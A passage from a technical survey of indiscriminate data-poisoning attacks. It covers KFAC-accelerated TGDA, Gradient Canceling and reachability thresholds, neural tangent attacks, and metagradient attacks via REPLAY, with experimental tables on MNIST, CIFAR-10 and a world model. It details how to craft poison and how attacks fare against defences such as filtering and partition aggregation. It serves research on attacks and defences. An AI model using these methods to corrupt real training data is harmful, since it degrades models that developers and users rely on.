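Most of the computation in a total gradient goes into solving the linear system with the Hessian. Liao and colleagues replaced the Hessian with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse developed in 2015 to train networks faster. KFAC simplifies the matrix in three ways.

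1. It drops the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the network's own outputs. The remaining matrix, called the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, has no negative curvature.
2. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one separate block per layer.
3. It approximates each block by combining two small matrices. One, A, averages the products of the layer's inputs with each other, and the other, B, describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs.

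A layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs has 78,400 weights, so its full block has about 6.1 billion entries. A and B together have about 625,000. The attacker can also invert them separately. If V is the gradient of the validation loss arranged in the shape of the layer's weights, the product with the inverse block is simply

B⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

No iterative solver is needed. Damping both matrices keeps the inverses stable.

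The third simplification replaces an average of products with a product of averages. Take a layer with a single weight and two training examples, whose squared inputs are 1 and 9 and whose output curvatures are 1 and 3. The true curvature is the average of 1 × 1 and 9 × 3, which is 14. KFAC multiplies the average squared input, 5, by the average output curvature, 2, and gets 10.

In a test on linear regression with 500 parameters and 100 examples, KFAC's error in the inverse was 0.8%, compared with 30% for three iterations of conjugate gradients and 7.8% for ten. With only 10 parameters, conjugate gradients were more accurate. Linear regression suits KFAC unusually well because the approximation is, in theory, exact for linear models.

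Liao and co-authors then reran TGDA with each solver at a budget of 3%. They also tested BOME, which avoids second derivatives. BOME lets the attacker adjust the model's parameters along with the poison, but limits how much further the training loss could fall. It estimates that amount with a few ordinary training steps. The table gives accuracy drops averaged over five runs.

| Model and data | Label flips | TGDA with Hessian | BOME | TGDA with KFAC |
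|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.52 | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.05 | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) |

KFAC did 1.7 to 2.7 times as much damage as the Hessian version in roughly a third to a half of the time. The MNIST results also confirm that the 2022 attacks were far from optimal, since attacks with the same budget did about twice as much damage or more.

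A more accurate hypergradient may not fully explain the gain. For these attacks, Liao and co-authors used a less computationally demanding variant of KFAC that estimates B from the ordinary training gradients, which adds another source of error. On logistic regression, an exact solution with the true Hessian would be more accurate, yet KFAC did almost twice the damage of the Hessian version. Conjugate gradients may have stopped well before reaching that solution, or KFAC's rougher direction may have led to a better optimum. Step sizes could also explain part of the gain if the Hessian version kept the 2022 settings, since Liao and co-authors list the reverse values, 0.1 for the attacker and 0.01 for the classifier.

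The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret. The clean network reached only 64.30% accuracy, five points below the 2022 network, and the Hessian version of TGDA lowered accuracy by less than half as much as it originally had. KFAC lowered accuracy by 3.44 points, less than the 4.29 points that Lu and co-authors first reported for TGDA.

KFAC was also less effective than a heuristic when the attacker could alter every training image slightly. In that test, conjugate gradients took 11.5 hours and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.36% to 78.23%, while KFAC took 3.8 hours and lowered it to 42.33%. The heuristic, a simpler method that makes the images easier to fit, lowered accuracy to 32.71% in under half an hour.

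### A bilevel attack without the Hessian

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies a method based on BOME to world models, which agents use to plan by predicting how the environment will respond to their actions. Differentiating through both the planning and the model's training would take too much computation, so the attack has two stages. The first uses the BOME-based method to find model parameters that would make the agent plan badly while keeping the model's predictions close to the truth. The second uses gradient matching to alter up to 10% of the 5,000 recorded transitions used for fine-tuning, to push the victim's model towards those parameters.

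On a simulated running dog, the poison lowered the agent's average score from 637 to 478. Installing the harmful parameters directly lowered it to 270, so the poisoned data did less than half as much damage. On a simulated cheetah, the poison lowered the score only from 838 to 806, while direct installation lowered it to 389. Hu and colleagues attribute such gaps to separating the two stages, because the attacker chooses harmful parameters in the first stage without checking whether poisoned data can produce them.

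## Gradient Canceling and the minimum amount of poison

Hu and colleagues did much more damage by installing harmful parameters in a model than by poisoning its training data. Lu and colleagues had already measured a similar gap in image classifiers in their 2023 study of the limits of poisoning. They wanted to know whether poisoning attacks are weak because attackers search badly or because a small amount of poison cannot do more damage.

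### Changing the parameters directly

Parameter corruption skips the training data and alters a trained model's parameters. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the change of a given size that raises the loss most. If a is a small change and g is the gradient of the loss, the loss rises by about a·g. The most harmful change of length r is therefore roughly

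a = r g / ‖g‖.

A random change of the same length has little effect because, with millions of parameters, it is almost at right angles to g. In an ImageNet model, changing each parameter by at most 0.001 in the direction given by the gradient lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 22.2%. Random changes of that size had no noticeable effect.

Lu and co-authors compared Gradient Canceling with total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) on MNIST. The relative change in the parameters is the size of the change divided by the size of the clean parameters.

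| Model | Clean accuracy | TGDA, 3% poison | Relative change under TGDA | Corruption, relative change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 89.56% | 2.45 | 69.80% |
| Small network | 98.04% | 96.54% | 0.55 | 76.51% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 98.02% | 0.74 | 73.24% |

According to the study, corruption lowered accuracy by 20 to 25 points. (The drops for the two networks are slightly larger when measured from the clean models; the study seems to have measured them from the poisoned ones.) Poisoning moved the parameters far enough to do similar damage, but mostly in harmless directions. It changed the networks' parameters about as much as corruption did, but lowered their accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. In logistic regression, it moved the parameters almost five times as far as corruption did, yet accuracy fell by less than 3 points.

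*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) suggests a different reason for such gaps. An attacker who tampers with gradients can respond to the model at every training step, while an ordinary poisoner has to prepare all the poisoned data before training starts. If so, poisoning would look much stronger when the attacker could also add new points at each step.

### Reachable parameters

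Training can settle at parameters w only if the gradient of the training loss is zero there. Let g(μ) be the average gradient at w on the clean examples and g(ν) the average gradient on the poison. With a budget of ε, the condition is

g(μ) + ε g(ν) = 0.

Lu and colleagues call w reachable if some permitted poison satisfies this equation. The attacker's choice of w fixes the gradient on the clean data, and the poison must contribute an equal and opposite gradient.

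For a model with a single best w, such as regularised logistic regression, a zero gradient at the target guarantees that full training ends there, but a neural network's training may still end at a different w.

### The threshold for logistic regression

In two-class logistic regression, the label y is +1 or −1, and an example's margin is m = y(w·x), which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient is −yx/(1 + e^m). Taking the inner product of this gradient with w leaves an expression in the margin alone:

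⟨w, gradient⟩ = −m / (1 + e^m).

The fraction m/(1 + e^m) is never larger than 0.2785, a value it reaches when m is about 1.28. For any poison at all, ⟨w, g(ν)⟩ is therefore at least −0.2785. Taking the inner product of the reachability condition with w then gives

0 = ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ + ε⟨w, g(ν)⟩ ≥ ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ − 0.2785ε,

so the budget must be at least

τ = max{⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.2785, 0}.

If ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is positive, training on the clean data would shrink w, so the poison has to push it outwards. The push from each poisoning point is limited. A point that the target misclassifies pulls w inwards, and one far on the correct side has little effect because its loss is already close to zero. The outward push is strongest for a point on the correct side at a margin of 1.28.

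Suppose every clean point has a margin of +1 or −1 under the target, which misclassifies a share p of them. A correctly classified point contributes −1/(1 + e), or −0.269, to the inner product, and a misclassified one contributes 0.731. The average is −0.269(1 − p) + 0.731p = p − 0.269. The threshold is (p − 0.269)/0.2785 when that is positive, and zero otherwise.

| Clean points the target misclassifies | Minimum budget |
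|---|---|
| 25% | Any positive amount |
| 30% | 11% |
| 40% | 47% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 100% | 263% |

Lu and colleagues checked the formula on 200 artificial points in two dimensions, using targets that misclassify every point. Their attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the budget was at or above τ.

### Inputs without limits

A budget of τ is enough only if the attacker can use inputs of any size. The proof places every poisoning point at the same position, x = αg(μ) with label +1, and adjusts α until the gradients cancel. A smaller budget requires more extreme points. For the target that misclassifies 25% of the points, α must be about 17 with a budget of 10% and about 112 with a budget of 1%.

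Pixel values have a fixed range, so an attacker may be unable to create such a point. The threshold is still a minimum, but the amount of poison actually needed can be much higher.

Linear regression has no threshold if inputs and labels are unlimited. In the straight-line example, the single poisoning point (3, −6.33) gives a slope of −1. If labels must stay between −2 and 2, no single permitted point can push the slope below about −0.07.

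### From decoy parameters to Gradient Canceling

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, had already used the zero-gradient condition to attack linear classifiers. Their KKT attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which any optimum of this kind must satisfy. They first train a model on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of some test examples to find "decoy parameters" that make many test errors but still fit the clean training data fairly well. They then look for poison that makes the gradient zero at these parameters.

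This removes the inner problem because the decoy stays fixed while the poison changes. Koh and co-authors also proved that an attack on a two-class linear SVM can place all its poison at two positions, one per class, without becoming less effective. For a given split of the poison between the classes, finding the two positions is a convex problem. They solved it for several splits and dozens of decoys and kept the best result.

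On the Enron spam dataset, with a budget of 3% and filters that removed suspicious training points, the KKT attack raised the test error from 3% to 22.5%, compared with 18.3% for projected gradient ascent with implicit differentiation. It reached an error of 17% in 27 seconds, while gradient ascent took 286 minutes and also used a GPU. The attacker in these experiments knew the test set.

Gradient Canceling, the attack in the 2023 study, extends the idea to neural networks. Parameter corruption supplies the target w, and the attacker then adjusts the poison by projected gradient descent to minimise

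½ ‖g(μ) + ε g(ν)‖².

Gradient Canceling computes the clean gradient only once. Each step multiplies the mixed derivative ∇ₓ∇_w ℒ, also used in implicit differentiation, by the uncancelled gradient. The method needs no inverse Hessian and retrains the model only after the poison is finished. Its objective fixes both the direction and the length of the poison's gradient, whereas gradient matching aligns only the direction.

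The choice of target can determine whether the search gets stuck in an inferior local optimum. In the original straight-line example, with the label fixed at −1, a target slope of 0 gives a clean gradient of −5 and a poison gradient of x. The attacker therefore minimises ½(x − 5)², which has no inferior local optima, so descent reaches x = 3 from every starting point. This is the best permitted attack, with a loss of 0.367, even though the final slope is 0.143 rather than the target of 0.

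A smaller target slope of 0.5 works less well. From any start above −1, descent ends near x = 1.45 and hits the target exactly, but the loss is only 0.125. From any start below −1, it ends at x = −3 with a loss of 0.092. Koh and colleagues also found in experiments that aiming for an unattainable decoy sometimes did more damage than reaching an easy one.

### Damage at different budgets

Lu and colleagues kept the target fixed for each model and varied the amount of poison. The table shows the fall in test accuracy, in percentage points, after training from scratch on the clean data plus the poison.

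| Model and data | Target installed directly | Gradient Canceling, 3% | 10% | 100% | TGDA, 3% | Gradient matching, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 2.79 | 3.33 |
| Small network, MNIST | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 1.50 | 2.82 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
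| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 4.42 | 5.53 |

At a budget of 3%, Gradient Canceling did about 2.5 to 9 times as much damage as TGDA, so poor search explains much of the earlier weakness. But part of the gain came from poison outside the normal pixel range. Clipping the MNIST poison to the range of the training images cut the drops at 3% to 11.28, 3.25 and 5.87 points. The KFAC version of TGDA later did more damage to a small MNIST network than this clipped attack did at the same budget.

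Filtering with SEVER reduced the accuracy drop for logistic regression from 22.79 to 12.81 points, but helped much less against clipped poison. Another defence, deep partition aggregation, trains many models on separate pieces of the data and combines their predictions by voting. With 1,200 pieces and a poisoning budget of 0.8%, it reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop from 2.77 to 1.66 points. However, splitting the data had already lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points, more than the attack did without the defence.

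### Why one threshold does not limit every attack

The published thresholds for the targets in the table range from 98% to 248%, yet a budget of 10% was enough to cause 90% of the target's damage in logistic regression and 81% in the convolutional network. Many other models are just as inaccurate as a given target, and some can be reached with much less poison, so an attacker who wants low accuracy does not need to reach one particular set of parameters.

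For example, halving every parameter of a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged but lowers its confidence. In the worked example, halving the parameters of the target that misclassifies half of the points reduces its margins to ±0.5 and its threshold from 83% to 22%. If inputs are unlimited, shrinking the target further brings the threshold arbitrarily close to zero, even for a target that gets every point wrong.

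Lu and co-authors tried halved targets on MNIST. With 3% poison, the accuracy drop for logistic regression rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points, so the original result was far from the best possible at that budget. The convolutional network's drop rose from 9.55 to 12.03 points. Gradient-based corruption may also pick poor targets. At a relative change of 0.1, it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.44 points, whereas random corruption lowered it by 27 points.

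The published thresholds are also not proven minimums. They use the two-class constant of 0.2785, although the tasks have 10 or 200 classes. Lu and co-authors also prove a limit for several classes, which is about four times smaller for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 11 times smaller for TinyImageNet. They preferred the two-class figure because it predicted their results better, but one of their own tests seems to contradict it. In that test, the target was the logistic regression model that TGDA had produced with a budget of 100%, and they calculated a threshold of 233%. If training had converged, TGDA had already reached that model with less than half as much poison. Gradient Canceling, given the same target and budget, lowered accuracy by 5.53 points, compared with TGDA's 8.97, so its search also fell short of what the budget allowed.

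Proving that no attack within a budget can cause a given drop in accuracy would require showing that every model with such a drop is unreachable within that budget. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that checking a large set of targets may take too much computation. The lower bound in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya et al., 2020) also applies to one target at a time. The paper's attack adds poisoning points one by one and provably approaches the target when the training loss is convex and suitably regularised, but it retrains the model in every round. In their study of single-image attacks, Xu and colleagues use the reachability threshold as a necessary condition for changing an image's label.

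### Frozen feature extractors

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested Gradient Canceling on victims who freeze a pretrained network and train only a linear layer on its features. This setup separates the difficulty of moving a linear model from the difficulty of making images that move it. The victim classified CIFAR-10 images using features learned without labels from either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 89.71% with the CIFAR-10 features and 93.03% with the ImageNet features. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with a poison budget of 3% in every row except the first.

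| Attack | CIFAR-10 features | ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful final layer installed directly | 36.56 | 43.64 |
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Poisoned images, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Poisoned images, limited | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Feature matching, outliers removed where present | 6.30 | 7.21 |

When the attacker could insert features directly, 3% poison did as much damage as installing the final layer, so that budget was enough. The attack still worked well when it had to use images with no limits on them, but the pixel values were about 100 times as large as normal with CIFAR-10 features and 290 times with ImageNet features. Most of the damage disappeared when the attacker had to keep pixel values in the normal range and the images close to real photographs.

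In feature matching, the attacker first computes harmful features, then searches for images that produce them and still resemble real ones. This did more damage than applying the limits to Gradient Canceling directly, so part of the earlier failure came from the search. With ImageNet features, feature matching lowered accuracy by 21.53 points, but 12% of its images had abnormal pixel values. Removing those images cut the drop to 7.21 points.

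### Altering the whole training set

At small budgets, an attacker gains little by replacing clean images instead of adding poisoned ones. When Lu and colleagues replaced 3% of MNIST instead of adding 3%, the accuracy drops grew by at most 0.25 points. But if the attacker alters every image, no clean gradient remains to cancel, so the threshold no longer applies, and even tiny changes to each image can ruin the model. Researchers often present these methods as protection for people who publish photographs but do not want anyone to train on them.

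The neural tangent generalisation attack, which Yuan and Wu published in 2021, solves a bilevel problem of this kind without running the training. For an extremely wide network that starts from random parameters and trains with squared loss, a formula gives the average prediction on the validation images after training time t:

f = K_vt K_tt⁻¹ (I − e^(−tK_tt)) Y.

Y contains the training labels. The matrices K_tt and K_vt contain values of the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two images affect the network during training. K_tt compares training images with each other, and K_vt compares validation images with training images. The attacker differentiates this formula with respect to the pixels and follows the gradient. In the straight-line example, the formula for training from w = 0 is w(x)(1 − e^(−(5 + x²)t)), which approaches the fully trained slope as t grows. The attack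 does not use the victim's architecture, but its solution to the inner problem is exact only for an idealised network of infinite width.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) compares the attack with seven other methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows six of the eight. Lower accuracy means more damage. The middle column is for adversarial training, in which the developer adds worst-case noise to the images during training. The last column shows how well logistic regression fit the altered training images; the figure for clean images is 48%.

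| Method | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, adversarial training | Linear fit to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent attack | 55.3% | 83.4% | 99.8% |
| DeepConfuse | 40.2% | 84.9% | 99.0% |
| Error-minimising noise | 30.8% | 72.4% | 100.0% |
| Synthetic patterns | 47.3% | 85.8% | 100.0% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 32.2% | 12.2% | 100.0% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 58.0% | 79.9% | 48.8% |

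DeepConfuse also tackles the bilevel problem, by training a second network to produce the noise. Error-minimising noise makes each image easier to fit, so the model learns the noise instead of the picture. The synthetic patterns and the one-pixel shortcut use no surrogate model, yet both did more damage than the neural tangent attack. The ranking could change with other models, since the ordinary-training tests used one pretrained network. The methods also did not all have the same limit on pixel changes. In an earlier comparison that Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite, the neural tangent attack took 5.2 hours, while a method that attacks a fixed model took half an hour.

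The near-perfect linear fits suggest why such simple methods work. If a simple pattern in the noise predicts the label, a network can learn that pattern instead of the object in the picture. It then fails on clean images, where the pattern is missing. This explanation does not cover every method, since autoregressive patterns are also effective but are not easy to fit linearly.

Defences can also undo much of the effect of this kind of noise. Adversarial training restored accuracy after the neural tangent attack to almost the 85% typical of clean data, and a linear transformation of the images raised another model's accuracy from 40.78% to 82.21%. Freezing the feature extractor also limits the damage. When a ResNet-18 was trained from scratch, error-minimising noise on every image reduced its accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%, but with frozen CIFAR-10 features, Lu and colleagues found a drop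 of only 7.55 points, about as much as feature matching caused with 3% poison.

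## Exact gradients through the whole training run

Gradient Canceling avoids the inner problem by choosing the target parameters in advance. In 2025, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and four co-authors returned to direct ascent on the validation loss, unrolling every training step. Their study, *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, calls the hypergradient a metagradient. They first had to compute it without running out of memory. Even the exact gradient was of little use on ordinary training set-ups, so they also changed how the model trains.

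### Replaying training from saved states

Unrolling needs each training step's state, which consists of the model's parameters and anything else the optimiser carries to the next step. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each parameter, so each state is three times the size of the model. For a model with 92 million parameters, one state takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, and the states for 1,024 steps take up about 1.1 terabytes.

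REPLAY, the algorithm in the 2025 study, saves a few of these states and recomputes the rest. The attacker first makes training deterministic by fixing the initial parameters, the order of the examples and every other random choice. Training from a saved state then always passes through the same later states. For a run of 16 steps, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Run training once and save the states before steps 1, 5, 9 and 13.
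2. Rerun steps 13 to 16 from the last saved state, this time keeping every state.
3. Differentiate back through those four steps and discard their states.
4. Do the same for steps 9 to 12, then 5 to 8, then 1 to 4.

The attacker never holds more than about eight states. In a longer run, the attacker divides each block into smaller blocks in the same way. If every block has k parts and training takes T steps, REPLAY stores on the order of k log_k T states and requires the computation of 1 + log_k T training runs. With 1,024 steps and k = 4, there are five levels, with blocks of 256, 64, 16, 4 and 1 steps, and four states at each level.

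| k | Stored states | Training runs | Memory for 92 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 11 | 22 GB |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 22 GB |
| 32 | 64 | 3 | 71 GB |
| 1,024 (every state) | 1,024 | 2 | 1,130 GB |

REPLAY only runs training forwards, so it avoids the rounding errors that build up when an attacker reverses the training steps. It gives the same hypergradient as storing every state.

The number of training runs understates the computation. An ordinary training step includes a backward pass through the network to find the gradient of the training loss. To differentiate that step, the attacker needs a second backward pass through the first one. This takes longer than an ordinary step, and much training software does not handle it efficiently, which Engstrom and colleagues discuss as a limitation of the method. The attacker also has to repeat the calculation after every change to the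 poison, so an attack with 100 updates at k = 32 would take the equivalent of at least 300 training runs.

One backward pass gives the gradient with respect to every pixel of every poisoning point, but only for one objective. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that studying many predictions separately takes one pass for each. They developed two methods that estimate the gradients for all the predictions from fewer passes, and tested them on an image network and a language model with 92 million parameters. An indiscriminate attack needs only one pass, because differentiation is linear and a single pass gives the gradient of the average loss over any number of validation images. The extra passes would matter to an attacker who wanted to compare a thousand possible target images before choosing one.

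Other researchers have since used REPLAY for work unrelated to attacks. *GUILD* (2026), for example, uses it to choose training data for robots that learn by imitation.

### Why an exact gradient can be useless

Engstrom and colleagues found that in standard training set-ups, the exact metagradient was often infinite or changed sharply with tiny changes to the data.

A gradient can become infinite because each training step may enlarge small differences between two runs. In one dimension, a step of size η multiplies a small difference in the parameter by 1 − ηc, where c is the curvature of the training loss. In the straight-line example, with x = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the factor is 0.4 and differences soon disappear. A neural network's training loss also has directions with negative curvature. If c is −1, the same step size gives a factor of 1.1, and 1,000 such steps multiply the difference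 by about 10⁴¹. This exceeds the largest ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer records infinity.

Adam can cause the problem in a single step. It divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses a version of Adam with a small constant under the root, which keeps the slope finite.

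A finite gradient can mislead as well. Suppose the attacker's objective is

A(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the objective by about 1, and the small wave on top has little effect on that total. Yet the exact gradient is 11 at x = 0 and −8.9 at x = 0.003. Both values are correct, but neither shows how the objective changes over a step of useful length, so an attacker who follows the gradient will stop at the nearest local maximum.

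Earlier attacks may have avoided this problem by accident. MetaPoison differentiated through only two training steps, so differences had little time to grow. Its gradients were biased, but they could have been steadier than exact gradients through a full run of ordinary training.

### Metasmoothness

The 2025 study's remedy is to make training respond more steadily to changes in the data. A function is smooth if its gradient changes little over a short distance. Metasmoothness is the same property for the whole training run, treated as a function of choices made beforehand, such as the pixels of the training images.

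Computing gradients at many points would take too long, so Engstrom and colleagues estimate metasmoothness from three ordinary training runs. The first uses the original data, z. The second uses data moved a distance h in some direction v, and the third uses data moved 2h in the same direction. If training is smooth, a parameter that rose between the first and second runs should usually rise again between the second and third. The score is

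S = Σ dᵢ sᵢ / Σ dᵢ,

where sᵢ is +1 if parameter i moved in the same direction both times and −1 if it reversed. The weight dᵢ is the size of the parameter's total change from the first run to the third. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is smoother. Three invented parameters show the calculation.

| Parameter | Original data | Moved by h | Moved by 2h | Direction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
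| First | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 | Same | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Same | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 | Reversed | 0.01 |

The score is (0.20 + 0.20 − 0.01)/0.41, or 0.95. The weights stop parameters that barely change from dominating the score. But they also hide some of the behaviour the score is meant to detect, because a parameter that jumps up and returns almost to its starting value gets almost no weight, however large the jump. The score covers only one direction and one distance, so a useful estimate needs several directions.

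Engstrom and colleagues tried many versions of ResNet-9, a small image network, and identified changes that raised the score:

- making the network wider;
- adjusting the batch size;
- placing the normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, before the activation functions rather than after them;
- scaling down the network's final outputs before computing the loss.

Smaller outputs probably help because they keep the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1, where the loss responds very unevenly to changes in the outputs. The published text describes 12 epochs and outputs divided by 10, but the table of settings lists 18 epochs and a factor of 0.125.

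The changes lowered accuracy only a little. The smooth network in the poisoning experiment reached about 92% on clean data, compared with 92.8% for a standard one. Gradient ascent on the validation loss also made more progress with the smoother versions, which is better evidence that the score is useful than its definition is.

### How well the gradients predict retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom then tested whether exact gradients through smooth training predict the effect of retraining on changed data. They removed random sets of 1% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the loss on individual test examples with the predicted loss. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B on instruction data, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

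These results are far better than the correlations Bae and colleagues found between influence functions and retraining. They suggest that the earlier estimates failed because of their approximations and the uneven response of ordinary training, not because data has an inherently unpredictable effect on a deep network.

The experiment fixed all the randomness in training, so the retrained model began from the same parameters and saw the remaining examples in the same order. An attacker cannot usually arrange this. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the error of a prediction into two parts:

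expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance between training runs.

Better gradients can reduce only the first part. If the test loss varies by 0.05 from one random start to another, a perfect forecast of the average will still miss a typical run by about 0.05. However, an attacker can compute gradients for several random starts and aim for poison that works on average.

### The attack on CIFAR-10

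The poisoning experiment used 40,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The attacker replaced 1,000 of them (2.5% of the total, or 2.6% of the remaining clean images). The attacker could change both labels and pixels, but pixel values had to stay within the normal range for an image.

In each round, Engstrom and colleagues trained a network from new random parameters, used REPLAY to compute the gradient of the validation loss, and took one step of projected gradient ascent on all the poison at once, about three million pixel values. Using new parameters each round discouraged poison that worked for only one random start and avoided the problem with warm starts.

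| Training set | Victim | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Smooth network | 92% |
| Poisoned by metagradients | Smooth network | 78% |
| Clean | Standard network | 92.8% |
| Poisoned by metagradients | Standard network | 82.6% |

The new attack raised the smooth network's error rate from 8% to 22%, while Gradient Canceling raised it by less than one percentage point under the same limits. The new attack added more than five points of error for each percentage point of poison, the kind of disproportionate damage that Lu and colleagues had hoped for in 2022.

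Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the damage, since label flips barely affected ResNet-18 in the 2022 experiments. The networks differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the optimisation caused most of the damage.

### Why Gradient Canceling had reported more

In Lu and colleagues' own tests, Gradient Canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.73 points with a 3% budget, almost the same drop as the new attack caused. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to the requirement that poisoned images have valid pixel values, since the larger figure was obtained without it.

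The pixel limit clearly matters, but it may not account for the whole difference. When Lu and colleagues clipped the finished poison to the normal range on MNIST, the damage fell by between 38% and 58% across three budgets and three models. A similar reduction on CIFAR-10 would have left a drop of about six to eight points, well above the result in the new comparison. That result is closer to what happened with the attack on frozen features, which lost most of its effect once the poison had to resemble real photographs.

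Other details could have contributed. Lu and colleagues added poison instead of replacing clean images, optimised the images but not their labels, and attacked a larger network. The developers of the new attack ran the later comparison, and Gradient Canceling depends heavily on the choice of target parameters, as the experiments with halved targets showed.

The straight-line example shows how strict limits can ruin an attack that aims at fixed parameters. Suppose the attacker wants a slope of −1, but the label must be −1 and x must stay between −3 and 3. At the target slope, the training gradient is

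x − x² − 10,

which is never zero. Its size is smallest at x = 0.5, so Gradient Canceling goes there from every starting point. Training on that poison gives a slope of 0.857 and a validation loss of 0.010. Direct ascent on the validation loss from the same point leads to x = 3 and a loss of 0.367, about 36 times as high. The target was out of reach, and coming as close as possible to cancelling its gradient produced almost harmless poison. Direct ascent measures the damage that training on the permitted poison would cause, so it has no such target to miss.

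### Victims who train differently

The main test favours the attacker because it targets a smooth network, for which the attacker's gradients are accurate. Few developers would choose their training settings to be metasmooth, so the test on a standard network is more informative. The poison did 10.2 points of damage to that network, about 73% of the damage to the smooth one. An attacker can apparently use smooth training as a surrogate and still seriously harm a model whose own gradients would have been useless.

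*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that optimised images can work under even larger changes in training. The study used metagradient descent to test the privacy protection of networks trained with differential privacy, which limits each example's influence by capping the size of its gradient and adding noise. In such a test, an auditor inserts a random half of a set of special images, called canaries, into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included, usually from the model's loss on each. Accurate guesses prove that the model has leaked at least a certain amount of information.

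Boglioni and colleagues optimised the canary images on a ResNet-9 with ordinary training. They remained effective on larger networks trained with differential privacy, both from scratch and by fine-tuning. In some settings, they more than doubled the leakage the audit could prove, compared with standard canaries.

This is encouraging for an attacker who does not know the victim's architecture or optimiser. However, a canary succeeds if training on it changes the model's response to that one image, while indiscriminate poison has to change predictions on thousands of other images. Noise and capped gradients might prevent this even when a canary still works.

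### What the result says about earlier failures

The 2025 result shows that a deep network trained from scratch can lose a lot of accuracy to 2.5% poison with valid pixel values. Earlier indiscriminate attacks on deep networks must therefore have had weak results partly because the attacks were weak, not only because the networks were resilient.

Compared with the 2017 attack, the new one used exact gradients, full training runs, smoother training, new initial parameters for each update, joint optimisation of all the poison, and a larger share of poison. It worked better with smoother networks, which is evidence that smoothness was important. No experiment separates the effects of all the other changes, so these results do not show which weakness of the 2017 attack mattered most.

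*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from language models about the length of the horizon. The researchers trained a generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the paraphrases would produce a chosen pattern in its weights. They computed how much each paraphrased article helped and used that value as the generator's reward. In one test, a 21 × 21 patch of weights moved in directions that formed a QR code, which requires far more precise control than lowering accuracy.

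For a simpler picture of the number 67, they compared metagradients through 1, 8 and 96 training steps, and always tested the result with 96 steps of training. Only the 96-step metagradients produced a perfect picture, and only on a second attempt with a different sample of articles. Overall, success was only weakly related to the number of steps, although more steps generally gave more stable results.

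The choice of optimiser mattered more. Thrush and colleagues succeeded when they computed metagradients through Adam but failed with plain gradient descent, even after trying up to 14 learning rates. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the metagradient reduces to the product of the training example's gradient and the goal's gradient. Gradient matching uses a scaled version of the same product. Differentiating through the victim's optimiser can therefore supply information that aligning gradients leaves out.

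Their generator produced all the text in that stage of training, so no clean examples counteracted it. A poisoning attacker with a small budget would have much less control.

### Larger datasets, filters and better attacks

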